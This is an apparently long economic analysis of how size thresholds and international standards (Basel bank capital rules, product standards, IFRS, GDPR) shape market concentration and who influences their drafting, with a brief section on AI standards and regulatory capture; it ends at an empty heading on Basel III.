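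A merger can take a bank past this range in one step. Two $6 billion banks would have $12 billion combined, enough to justify the $1 million cost. A $9.8 billion bank that buys a $500 million lender would have only $10.3 billion, so the limit discourages small purchases more than large ones. The US leverage ratio rules make this worse because they give no grace period to a bank that stops qualifying through a merger. It must follow the risk-weighted rules from the quarter in which the deal closes.

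Size limits can even increase concentration. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation of the whole banking market, banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained market share under the act, although they faced the strictest rules. Banks between the two limits shrank to avoid regulation, and fewer small banks opened because they would have worse prospects if they grew. But the overall effects were very small. The number of banks fell by 0.18 percent, and the output of firms that depend on bank loans fell by 0.02 percent.

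### Where the risk goes, and who draws the line

Exempting small banks can be risky even when each one is harmless on its own. Buttigieg (2024), in *Proportionality in EU Financial Regulation*, warns that small banks with similar business models may together become important to the whole system. If hundreds of local lenders hold the same kind of property loan, a fall in property prices would hurt them all at once.

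Exempting smaller firms is more dangerous when the size threshold is high. Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, five years after Congress voted to relax the rules for banks of that size. Weak management and rising interest rates were also to blame. But the US government considered the failure dangerous enough to protect all the bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit.

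Strict rules above a limit can also push lending out of banks. Alvero and colleagues point out that borrowers may turn to lightly regulated non-bank lenders, which would lower the cost of the rules to borrowers but could make the financial system more fragile.

Firms near a limit also have good reason to lobby over where it falls. The PRA first proposed a limit of £15 billion for its small-bank regime. Several respondents called that a barrier to growth. UK Finance (2022), a trade body for banks, asked for £25 billion and suggested that regulation might help explain why no new British bank had grown large. The PRA chose £20 billion. One respondent to its later consultation still wanted a higher limit, and the PRA has promised to review the criteria by the end of 2028.

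Supporters of exemptions in one country cite the limits set in others. KZBS, an association of Polish cooperative banks, lists the Swiss, British and American limits in its case for simpler rules, *Simplification of regulations for small banks* (2026). World Commerce Review's *Reforming EU banking regulations* describes a 2025 proposal by German supervisors to let simple EU banks with less than €10 billion in assets replace risk-weighted requirements with a leverage ratio. Large banks may resist such relief because it helps their smaller competitors. In Switzerland, they opposed plans to relax the rules for smaller banks, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Private bankers seeking break from Swiss crisis-era rules* (2017).

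### Flat and gradual thresholds

Much of the growth penalty comes from adding the whole cost at a single point. If regulators instead phased in the $1 million evenly between $10 billion and $15 billion, each extra $1 billion in assets would cost a bank $0.2 million a year. The bank whose best size is $11 billion would then grow to about $10.9 billion instead of stopping at $10 billion. But every bank in the range would have a slight reason to stay smaller. A bank with a best size of $13 billion, which a flat threshold would not have held back, would stop at about $12.8 billion.

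Few compliance tasks can be increased gradually as a bank grows. A bank either runs a stress test or does not, for example. Regulators can make the overall burden rise more gradually by starting different obligations at different sizes, or by tying each exemption to the relevant risk. Castro Carvalho, Hohl and colleagues give the example of a simpler market-risk method for any bank with a small trading business. A bank that outgrows one such exemption keeps the others. But these approaches make the rulebook more complicated, as one respondent warned the PRA when it was considering several layers of rules.

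The PRA's three-year average is a simpler way to soften the threshold. A bank growing by 8 percent a year would have about £22.4 billion in assets by the time its average reached £20 billion. This gives the bank time to prepare, and a bank whose assets rise only temporarily stays in the regime. A bank that expects to keep growing still faces the full increase in cost at a later date.

The penalty for crossing a threshold also depends on how large the compliance cost is relative to the profit of a firm at that size. The same is true of the compute and revenue thresholds in AI laws. For a bank that earns 1.6 percent on $10 billion in assets, a fixed cost of $1 million is 0.6 percent of profit. If the threshold were $100 million, the same cost would be more than 60 percent of profit, and few banks would choose to cross. Raising a threshold therefore makes it less of an obstacle to growth, but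 leaves more of the market, and more of its risk, under the lighter rules.

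## Evidence from product standards, accounting rules and privacy law

Basel II gave the largest banks a cheaper way to calculate their capital requirements, and few rules in other industries offer large firms anything similar. Even without such an option, large exporters, listed companies and internet firms mostly fared better than small ones under common rules, but their advantage was often small or temporary, and its causes varied.

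### Strict standards abroad

Governments can complain to the World Trade Organization about foreign rules on food safety, animal health and plant health that they think block their exports. In *Product Standards and Margins of Trade*, Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2013) used 80 complaints that the EU raised between 1996 and 2005 to identify restrictive standards. They matched these standards to French customs records, which show what each firm exported to each country each year, and compared exports subject to a standard with an unresolved complaint against exports that were not.

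A restrictive standard made a firm 1.5 percentage points less likely to export the product in a given year to the country that imposed the standard, a relative fall of about 2 percent. The value of the median firm's exports fell by about 20 percent. Fontagné and colleagues give 22 percent because they read a difference in logarithms as a percentage. A simpler version of their model, which ignores how important each market is to French exporters, implies a 9 percent fall.

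Larger exporters lost fewer sales, and the coefficients in the fuller model imply no loss for a firm with about ten times the median firm's total exports. Fontagné and colleagues suggest that a firm selling many products in many countries can pay for compliance with money from unaffected markets, and then faces fewer competitors. Price changes are consistent with this explanation. The average price of the affected exports rose by 8 percent in the most cautious estimate and by much more in others, although this may only be because the firms that stayed sold more expensive products.

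These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary standard, because governments complain only about rules that hurt their exporters. They also don't cover producers in the importing country. A rule that keeps out small French cheesemakers may protect hundreds of small local ones, so concentration in that market could rise or fall.

Part of the burden comes from proving compliance. Inspection and testing procedures were involved in 24 of the EU's complaints, and the standards themselves in 31. Fontagné and colleagues also cite Chen, Otsuki and Wilson (2006), who found in a survey of 619 firms in 17 developing countries that foreign testing procedures reduced the share of output that firms exported by 19 percent.

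### Sharing a standard

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, studied what exporters gain from a common standard. They used a database of more than a million voluntary product standards, on subjects such as screw threads and mobile phone networks, to record when the national standards bodies of two countries adopted the same document. They then tested whether trade in the product between those countries grew faster than other trade. The study covered 26 countries between 1995 and 2014.

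Each shared standard increased trade in the product by an average of 0.59 percent, usually after about two years. The effect is small, but about 42 percent of the trade flows in the data gained a shared standard in any given year. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that shared standards added 0.30 percentage points a year to trade growth, compared with 0.06 points from tariff cuts.

Trade in the affected products had not been growing unusually fast in the four years before the first shared standard, as it might have been if exporters had lobbied for shared standards in markets where they already expected to grow. The effect was also similar, at 0.73 percent, for European standards, which the national bodies in the European system must adopt whether or not local firms asked for them.

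French customs records show that exports by the largest quarter of exporters rose by 1.1 percent, while the other three quarters had no statistically significant gain. The number of exporters did not change, although an earlier draft, *No Double Standards* (2019), had reported that more firms entered. This counts against the idea that a common rule mainly helps small firms start to export.

The estimates don't clearly show that only the largest exporters gained. Those for the two middle quarters are about 0.5 percent, but their margins of error include 1.1 percent. The data rule out a gain that large only for the smallest quarter.

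The effect on concentration is small. If the largest quarter of exporters start with 90 percent of sales in a product and only they gain, eight shared standards raise that figure to 90.7 percent. Small exporters lose some share but do not have to leave the market, because the standards are voluntary and a firm that cannot afford to adopt one can keep selling its old product.

Together, the two studies suggest that strict rules and shared standards both favour large exporters. Strict rules reduce small firms' sales and drive some of them out, while shared standards raise large firms' sales. A compulsory international standard such as Basel III combines the two effects.

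However, the studies differ in more than strictness and sharing. One covers compulsory rules, mostly on food and farm products, and the other voluntary, mostly technical standards. Reyes (2011) comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing. According to Fontagné and colleagues, more US manufacturers began exporting to the EU when it aligned its electronics standards with international ones. The new exporters were highly productive, so the shared standard seems to have helped firms that were nearly ready to export rather than the smallest firms.

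### Audit fees under international accounting rules

A private board based in London writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of rules for company accounts. The EU and Australia have required listed companies to use them since 2005.

The average audit fee across all publicly traded Australian companies rose by 23 percent in the year they switched to IFRS. Fees had already been rising, and the increase attributable to IFRS was a little over 8 percent. Small companies had disproportionately large increases, which suggests that part of the cost was fixed. Even for a small client, an auditor has to learn the new rules and check how the client converted its old accounts.

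An 8 percent increase adds A$8,000 to a A$100,000 audit fee. That is too little to drive many companies out of business or off the stock exchange, so higher fees alone are unlikely to have made markets much more concentrated. Companies also had to pay to retrain staff and change their systems. But companies publish their audit fees, so researchers do not have to rely on managers' estimates, as they do in surveys of community banks.

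It is less clear how long the extra cost lasts. *IFRS adoption/reporting and auditor fees* finds that audit fees in the United Kingdom stayed higher in the years after the switch. The four largest audit firms and smaller firms raised fees by similar amounts, so the largest firms do not seem to have used the new rules to charge a premium. According to *Does the impact of IFRS on audit fees differ*, companies that adopted the standards early paid more than later adopters, whose fees were significantly higher only in the year of the switch. The increases reflected extra hours of audit work.

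Late adopters may have benefited from what auditors had learned on earlier clients. If so, regulators could reduce small firms' costs by giving them a later deadline, without permanently exempting them, because large firms would then pay for most of the auditors' learning.

### Website suppliers after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a regional law rather than an international standard, but it applies to firms anywhere that target people in the EU. It limits how firms collect, use and share personal data. Since 25 May 2018, regulators have been able to fine a firm up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

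Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. When a browser loads a page, it also contacts these vendors' computers, so software can record which vendors a site uses. The researchers scanned the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites once just before the deadline and 13 times in the following six months, using a connection that made them appear to be in France.

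A vendor's market share here is its share of all connections between sites and vendors. One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, and the HHI had risen 17 percent, from 146 to 171. In advertising, where sites made the deepest cuts, the index rose 25 percent, from 348 to 436.

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the index would have fallen from 46 to 43. Both companies lost customers, but their rivals lost more. For example, the proportion of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent, while its share of all connections rose from 3.4 to 3.6 percent.

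The index is low because most sites use several vendors and because it counts connections instead of money. Google and Facebook together received 56 percent of the world's spending on digital advertising. Even an equal split between them would give an HHI of at least 1,568 for that spending. The study therefore shows how websites' choices changed, not how much power the largest vendors had over prices.

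Most of the increase in concentration had disappeared by early December 2018, when the overall index was back at 146, but advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated than before the deadline. Johnson and colleagues urge caution about the later figures because they had no comparison group, as even sites outside Europe had changed their behaviour. Vendor use had also grown by 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so some of the recovery may be growth that would have happened without the GDPR. In that case, the law was still reducing vendor use at the end of the year.

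The vendors' own fixed costs probably did not cause the initial rise. About three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within a few days of the deadline, far too quickly for compliance costs to have put so many vendors out of business. Websites had instead disconnected vendors that still existed. Google and Facebook also created extra work for websites in 2018, because neither had joined the industry's system for passing on users' consent choices.

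Concentration rose by 25 points both at sites that used tools to inform visitors or ask for consent and at sites that didn't. This is evidence against another theory, that concentration rose mainly because users consent more readily to sharing data with companies they know. If that were the main cause, the rise should have been larger at sites with the tools.

Legal caution better explains why sites cut vendors. Concentration rose by 19 percent among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6 percent among the rest. Sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. They had less to gain from serving Europeans, but a fine would still be based on their worldwide revenue. The later recovery also fits this explanation, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

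When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Caution does not explain this preference. Site owners may have expected Google to comply better with the law or to bring in more advertising revenue. The data cannot separate these motives, but either way the increase in concentration came from websites' own choice of suppliers.

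Under this mechanism, unlike those in the standard economic models, a small vendor can comply fully at little cost and still lose customers. Exempting small vendors from the rules would not help them if their customers remained liable for what happened to the data. A certificate that customers and regulators trusted might help more.

### Fewer apps, but perhaps not because of the GDPR

The GDPR may have had a larger effect on small app developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and then fell by about a third within a year. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

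Janßen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the GDPR adds a compliance cost and reduces what an app can earn from its users' data. As in the entry model, newcomers should react first, because existing apps have already paid for their development. In the data, the number of new apps did start to fall before the deadline.

In the team's survey of 650 German app developers, 85 percent named administrative burdens as a challenge of the GDPR. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers support the claim that the GDPR reduced the number of apps, but not necessarily the estimated size of the reduction, since a developer who removed one app may have kept many others. The survey also missed developers who had already left the business.

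Another likely cause of the fall in the number of existing apps is that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, as researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR deadline. Apple had been removing old apps for years, and its store had no comparable drop. The Oxford researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but the claim that it removed a third of them is not well supported.

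The evidence on new apps is stronger. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps fell by about half on both Google's and Apple's stores, and a clean-up by Google cannot explain the fall on Apple's. But the decline began around the middle of 2017, and something else that affected both stores, such as a more crowded market, may have contributed.

Losing a third of all apps would have had little effect on concentration, because those that left had few users. If they accounted for 1 percent of app use and their users moved to the remaining apps in proportion to size, the HHI would rise by only 2 percent. The loss of new apps could matter more. The number that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by almost the same percentage as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which ideas would succeed. Assuming that the GDPR caused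 the whole decline in new apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about 32 percent.

Later research suggests that the GDPR raised most firms' costs only slightly. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US firms and finds that the EU firms reduced data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent. It estimates that the law made data 22 percent more expensive to use but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small share of most firms' costs. The effect could be much larger for an app that depends on targeted advertising.

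Their estimate comes from changes in how firms use data and computing, so it probably misses legal fees and other costs that do not affect those decisions. Surveys suggest that such costs are partly fixed. Typical compliance costs range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones, according to surveys cited in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. Large firms pay about 41 times as much, but a multinational can easily have several hundred times the revenue of a medium-sized firm.

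Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, concludes that most studies, though not all, find that the GDPR harmed firms or competition. It also describes some real improvements in privacy, which neither the HHI nor the number of apps measures.

### Which rules favour large firms

Large firms had some advantage in every sector, but the source of that advantage varied.

| Rule | Who fared better | Most likely reason |
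|---|---|---|
| Strict food and farm standards abroad | Large exporters, which lost fewer sales | Small firms cannot spread the cost or avoid the rule |
| Shared voluntary standards | The largest exporters, which sold more | One investment serves many countries |
| International accounting rules | Large listed companies, slightly | Part of the audit cost is fixed |
| GDPR, website vendors | Google and Facebook, mainly for a few months | Cautious customers kept the leading vendors |
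| GDPR, apps | Existing popular apps, to an uncertain extent | New apps must cover development and compliance costs |
| Basel II | Banks with approved models | Each loan needs less capital |

Compulsory rules seem to force small firms out of a market, while voluntary ones only slow their growth. The strict food standards pushed some exporters out of a market, but the voluntary standards had no measurable effect on the number of exporters. A voluntary standard loses this advantage if large buyers require it.

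Small firms gained mainly where a rule created new demand. After the GDPR deadline, websites' use of vendors that sell privacy compliance tools more than doubled by the end of 2018, although these vendors still served few sites. Even this market soon became more concentrated, and its HHI rose from 3,825 to 5,985. A common rule can also help firms that were nearly large enough to sell abroad, as it did for US electronics makers.

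Countries that adopt the same rules may enforce them differently. One aim of the GDPR was to replace differing national privacy laws, but national regulators still enforce it, and firms regard some regulators as much stricter than others. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. A small firm that sells in several countries may therefore still need local legal advice.

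Large firms' advantage seems to last longest when a rule lowers their cost on each additional sale. The increase in audit fees didn't last as long for later adopters of the accounting standards, and websites returned to smaller vendors when no fines followed. Basel II gave large banks an advantage that was harder for small banks to overcome, because it applied to every new loan.

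## Who writes international standards

Basel II gave large banks a lasting advantage, and many political scientists think the banks got it by helping to write the rules. They call this regulatory capture, in which a rule is shaped to suit the firms it governs instead of the public. The argument requires that large firms took part in drafting the standard, changed its text, and gained market share as a result. There is plenty of evidence that firms take part. The evidence that they changed the text is good for some provisions and weak for others, and few studies examine whether those changes affected market shares.

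### How firms take part

Banks take part most visibly through the Basel Committee's public consultation on each draft. Large banks tend to write their own replies, while small banks reply through associations, according to *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022). The first draft of Basel II drew about 250 industry comments, according to Goldbach's study of the talks. But replies arrive after the regulators have agreed on a draft among themselves.

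Banks have no seats on the Basel Committee, but company employees sit on the technical committees of private standards bodies such as ISO and draft clauses. Sending an engineer to meetings for several years is a fixed cost that large firms can bear more easily.

People also move between banks and regulators. Marc Saidenberg headed regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008, then helped draft Basel III for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the same years, several former officials from the Committee's member central banks took posts at the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for the world's largest banks.

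Finally, regulators need information that only firms have. Lall argues in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that the people who understand complex financial rules best have often spent years at the largest banks, so regulators ask them for advice and feasibility studies. Regulators can check some of what they are told. In 2010 the IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would reduce output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1 percent by 2015. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated a loss of 0.38 percent.

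### Did large banks get Basel II because they arrived first?

Lall's (2012) *From failure to failure* is the best-known account of capture in Basel II. He argues that whoever joins a negotiation first has the most influence, because each later stage builds on earlier work and makes it harder to start again. Firms with personal contacts among the regulators hear about the agenda first. Lall limits the argument to negotiations whose results no parliament seriously examines, since a parliament could otherwise reject the deal at the end.

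The internal ratings-based (IRB) approach is his main example. The IIF asked the Committee to recognise banks' own credit-risk models in November 1997, almost a year before the Committee announced that it would replace Basel I. Regulators were sceptical. Economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large US banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft of the replacement, in 1999, covered the idea in only a few paragraphs.

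The IIF then lobbied harder, and by mid-2000 the Committee's working group on credit risk was working informally with it on the details. Small banks became aware of the change only when the second draft set out the approach in full in 2001. An official of a US community bank association told Lall that by the time it got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone". Developing countries' objections also failed, and the credit-risk rules changed little before the final text of 2004. In its 2006 impact study, the Committee predicted that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks using the advanced models and rise by 1.7 percent for banks on the standardised approach.

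Large banks also won a change on securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities. The 1999 draft gave securities with the top credit rating a risk weight of 20 percent at every bank. Industry groups called the weights too high for banks with advanced models, and the Committee cut the figure to 7 percent for those banks and left it at 20 percent for the rest. At the 8 percent minimum capital ratio, a large bank with €100 million of these securities needed €0.56 million of capital and a small bank needed €1.6 million.

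Lall compares the Committee's first proposal, the industry's request and the final rule, and counts a change towards the request as a sign of influence. He then uses documents and interviews to check whether the request came before the change. This is much stronger evidence than showing that bankers and regulators knew each other, but it doesn't rule out that the regulators had their own reasons for the change. Basel I required the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one, and the Committee wanted rules that followed risk more closely. Using banks' own models was one obvious way to do that.

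The timing also fits some of Lall's examples less well. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, and the IIF wanted banks to use their own models instead. Lall traces the Committee's change of mind to a confidential dialogue that its chairman and the head of the IIF agreed to start in March 1995. But in April 1995 the Committee published a 55-page framework accepting the models. It had probably begun the work before the dialogue started, perhaps because of earlier lobbying or because its own staff preferred the models.

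### Young's objection

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) reached a different conclusion about the same negotiations. Drawing on archives and interviews with participants, it found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to influence it. Where they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter.

Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), explains how he reached this view. He treated each lobbying campaign as a case and compared those that succeeded with those that failed, rather than starting from the provisions that large banks won. The campaigns took place internationally and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Only a particular, fragile combination of conditions produced influence, and conflict among businesses strongly affected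 the result.

Lall's explanation of why large banks won some very valuable provisions can be reconciled with Young's finding that access alone did not win them most of what they wanted. Goldbach coded the positions of different groups in documents from the Basel II talks and found that regulators adopted 17 proposals from international banks and rejected 26. Of the Basel Committee's own proposals, 28 were adopted and 17 rejected. The banks' success rate of 40 percent is well below what full capture would produce, and it may overstate their influence, because Goldbach counts a proposal as adopted whenever the final text agrees with it, even if regulators would have done the same anyway.

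However, a count of proposals weights them all equally, and permission to use internal models could be worth more to a large bank than all 26 rejected proposals together. To measure large banks' overall gain, a researcher would need to estimate how much capital each proposal, adopted or rejected, would have saved them.

The accounts do make different predictions, and later events provide some evidence:

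| Situation | If early access decides | If influence is conditional | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks win a provision early | It stays | It can be reversed | The Committee adopted internal models in 2004 and restricted them in 2017 |
| Others object late | They fail | They sometimes succeed | Small banks failed in 2001, but US banks blocked a national proposal after 2023 |
| Large banks oppose a new rule | Regulators weaken or drop it | Some rules pass unchanged | Regulators weakened or delayed 11 of 30 proposals in Basel II and III |

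Basel III is harder for Lall to explain. In 2011 he counted it as another capture, partly because the Committee had made a limit on total borrowing and an extra capital requirement for the most important banks non-binding for the time being. The Committee later made both binding. Basel III also raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, with a further buffer that brought the total to 7 percent. Lall treats this increase as a victory for the banks because some economists wanted at least twice as much, but the banks still did worse than under the old rule. Commain (2022) starts from the same puzzle of why Basel III contained both important concessions to the industry and demanding new tools that the industry had strongly opposed.

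### Regulators and their largest banks

Haselmann and colleagues tested the argument on all 30 issues in Basel II and III for which the Committee had published proposals. They compared the positions of regulators from five large economies and the EU with those of the largest bank in each. The Committee keeps its discussions secret, so they relied mainly on leaks to the trade publication Risk.net.

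Regulators opposed a proposal 36 times, and every time their largest bank opposed it too. In another 83 cases, the largest bank objected but its regulator did not. Regulators were much more likely to side with their largest bank when the rule would hurt it more than its foreign rivals. They joined it in 28 of the 36 cases where it objected more strongly than the largest banks elsewhere, but in only 8 of the 83 cases where the largest banks all objected equally.

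Regulators seem to defend their own country's largest bank against foreign competitors. Because the Committee decides by consensus, one determined regulator can delay or weaken a rule for everyone. Proposals that affected countries' largest banks unequally were the most likely to be weakened. This pattern does not fit Lall's account, which is close to one of a single lobby of international banks controlling the Committee.

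Once the researchers took the largest bank's view into account, small banks had no measurable effect on regulators' positions, even in countries where they had a relatively large share of the market. For example, European regulators did not oppose all of Basel III's strict disclosure rules, although small banks had fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost. Some small German and French banks supported higher capital requirements for banks with internal models. Young found that business pressure sometimes made standards tougher, and lobbying for stricter rules on competitors is one way this could happen.

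The researchers also measured the tone of about 1,500 speeches by regulators from 2009 to 2016. Regulators' tone became less favourable to regulation after a proposal that their country's largest bank opposed, but their tone on other economic subjects did not change. The link was stronger among regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years, at least on issues where the largest banks disagreed. This supports the idea that working at a large bank influences regulators' views, though people who choose to work at one may already share its views.

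The data on regulators' positions could exaggerate the link. The researchers recorded a regulator as supportive or neutral if they found no report that it opposed a proposal. Journalists may be more likely to hear of a regulator's opposition when a big bank is also complaining, so the data could miss some cases in which a regulator objected alone.

The study also starts from published proposals, so it would miss earlier influence, which matters most in Lall's account. If banks persuade regulators to put something into the first full draft, they have no reason to oppose it later, and no change appears in the record. The best evidence of this would be the Committee's internal papers from before the first draft, with dates that show whether an idea came from its own staff or from a bank.

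### The complaint that Basel is closed

Banks say they have too little influence. In *What happens in Basel doesn't stay there*, written for the American Bankers Association, Carney (2025) says that the Basel Committee asks for comments after it has made the key decisions, and that US regulators then treat the agreement as settled. Carney is mainly concerned about outsiders such as farmers, small businesses and home buyers, who often do not hear about a Basel rule until US agencies propose it. Carney wants US regulators to seek public comment before negotiating, and Congress to supervise them more closely.

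Lall makes almost the same complaint on behalf of small banks, but this one comes from an association that was fighting higher capital requirements. Inviting more groups to comment early might not weaken large banks' position, because many of those groups would repeat the banks' warning that stricter rules make credit more expensive.

Influence at home can also compensate for joining the Basel negotiations late. *Basel Endgame*, an essay on the 2023 US proposal to implement the last part of Basel III, concludes that fierce industry opposition effectively killed the proposal. National approval of Basel rules was not, in this case, the formality that Lall assumed. Goldbach likewise notes that groups that join late can succeed if they raise enough alarm at home, since a committee that needs everyone's agreement cannot ignore them.

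Countries outside the Committee have no such veto. When the Committee negotiated Basel II, its members were almost all rich economies, yet more than 100 countries wrote the result into law. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) explains that regulators and large banks in poorer countries adopt international standards partly to improve their reputation with foreign investors and regulators. A small bank there may therefore have to comply with a rule that neither it nor its government helped write.

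### Private standards and firms that want strict rules

In private standards bodies, influence seems to depend more on national organisation. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises Büthe and Mattli's survey of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews about three of these bodies: ISO, its sister body for electrical standards (the IEC), and the board that writes international accounting rules. Firms did best when they learned about a new project early and their country presented a single position. European firms had this advantage in product standards because their national and regional bodies were well coordinated, and US firms had it in accounting.

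If Büthe and Mattli are right, a small firm with a good national standards body may have more influence than a large firm from a country whose standards bodies compete with each other. Lall objects that their theory cannot explain why firms from the same country differ so much in their success, as they did in Basel. Both sides agree that early information matters, and each could be right about different institutions.

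Lall also argues that large British and American audit firms gained business when international accounting rules adopted the method they knew best, which records assets at current market prices. This would link influence over a standard's text to market share. But audit fees in Britain give the argument little support, because the largest firms did not raise their fees by more than smaller firms did.

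Large banks wanted Basel to require less of them, but large firms in some other industries have supported strict rules for everyone. Gulotty's *Narrowing the Channel* (2020) argues that testing, labelling and registration requirements impose fixed costs that drive out small exporters, which lets multinationals charge higher prices and gain market share, much as in the model of raising rivals' costs. Governments accept this because multinationals have local subsidiaries that employ people and pay taxes. His cases include a US toy safety law and REACH, the EU's rules on chemicals, and he finds substantial support for both among large multinationals.

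A company that supports a standard did not necessarily write it. A large toymaker may support compulsory testing because a competitor's unsafe toys hurt sales across the industry, or because it already tests its products and expects some law to pass anyway. To show that it wanted to exclude competitors, a researcher would need evidence that it asked for provisions that raise small firms' costs without making toys safer, or that it opposed exemptions for those firms.

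Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and colleagues (2024) find that multinationals dominate lobbying on the regulatory parts of trade policy, such as environmental and labour standards. In the paper's model, lobbying by foreign multinationals can raise or lower a country's welfare, depending partly on whether their interests conflict with those of domestic firms.

Basel's internal models are still the clearest case in which large firms asked for a provision, regulators adopted it and the firms then gained business. However, much of the gain came from the low risk estimates that German banks reported after supervisors had approved their models, rather than from what the banks had negotiated.

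### AI standards

Frontier AI has the conditions that Lall thinks favour the best-informed firms. A few companies build the most capable models and hold much of the knowledge about how to test them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for, such as watching for illegal use of a model and making its safeguards hard to get around. Anyone who writes a standard for these tasks will need the developers' help.

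National standards bodies send experts to the working groups of the ISO and IEC joint committee on AI. The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act works in a similar way. Many of the experts work for companies or consultancies, and a multinational can have employees in several national delegations. Companies therefore take part in writing the standards, but to show that they influence the result, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts with what each company asked for, as Lall did for Basel II. Büthe and Mattli's results suggest that European firms could do well in these committees even though most of the leading AI developers are American.

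The leading AI developers have not lobbied as a bloc. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign. That September, Anthropic endorsed California's bill on frontier AI, which later became law. If the pattern Young found in banking also holds for AI, such divisions make it harder for the industry to get what it wants. These divisions do not show why a company supports a rule. A developer that already publishes safety plans might favour a law requiring them because it thinks the law is needed, because its competitors would have to spend more to comply, or both.

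Ball's own proposal would give firms a different kind of influence, through their choice of certifier. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost and method. Competition could keep fees down, but developers would also have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, and certifiers to please their largest customers. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, which would work only if government oversight of the certifiers were strong enough.

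Large developers could also benefit from a rule without lobbying to change it. Ball points out that a threshold based on today's most advanced models will cover many more models as the technology improves, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The largest developers would gain an advantage if lawmakers left the threshold unchanged. A study that looked only for changes in the text would miss this advantage.

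## How long international standards take to agree and apply

Updating an international rule is slow because reaching agreement takes a long time, and applying the rule can take even longer. The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017. Nine years later, British banks have not started to apply it, and American banks have no start date.

### Counting the years

How long a standard took depends on the starting point, which in the table is the first draft that the standard-setting body published or, for the accounting standard, the decision to take up the subject. First legal application is the earliest date on which a member country required its large firms to comply. The last column shows when large firms in the United States, the EU and the UK all had to comply. It excludes phase-in periods, which can add several years.

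| Standard | Start | Agreed text | Time to agree | First legal application | In force in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months | By the end of 1990, at an interim minimum | End of 1992 |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | 2007 | 2014 |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009 | December 2010 | 1 year | 2013 | 2014 |
| Basel III, final part | May 2012 | December 2017 | 5 years 7 months | 2023 | Not yet |
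| IFRS 17 (insurance accounting) | April 1997 | May 2017 | 20 years | January 2023 | US companies do not use it |

The figure for Basel I is misleadingly short, because the members had settled most of their differences before they published a draft. The Basel Committee dates its concern about bank capital to the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis began, which would make the process about six years long. Counting from the Committee's founding at the end of 1974 gives more than thirteen years, but it spent much of that time working out which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. The choice of starting date matters less for Basel II, because the Committee describes almost six years of preparation, about a year more than the table shows.

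IFRS 17 took the longest. The accounting board's predecessor began work on accounting for insurance contracts in 1997, and in 2004 the board issued an interim standard that let insurers keep most of their national methods. It published full drafts of the replacement in 2010 and 2013 before issuing the final text, then postponed the start date from 2021 to 2022 and again to 2023.

An ordinary ISO standard is quicker. According to Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for people who write standards, a project has 24 months to reach the draft on which all member countries vote, and up to 36 months to reach publication. ISO sets limit dates along the way and may eventually cancel a project that misses them. Some projects still take longer than planned. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records a committee extending a project on trade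 data from 24 months to 36, after the project leader decided less than four months into the work that 24 would not be enough.

### Basel III in December 2026

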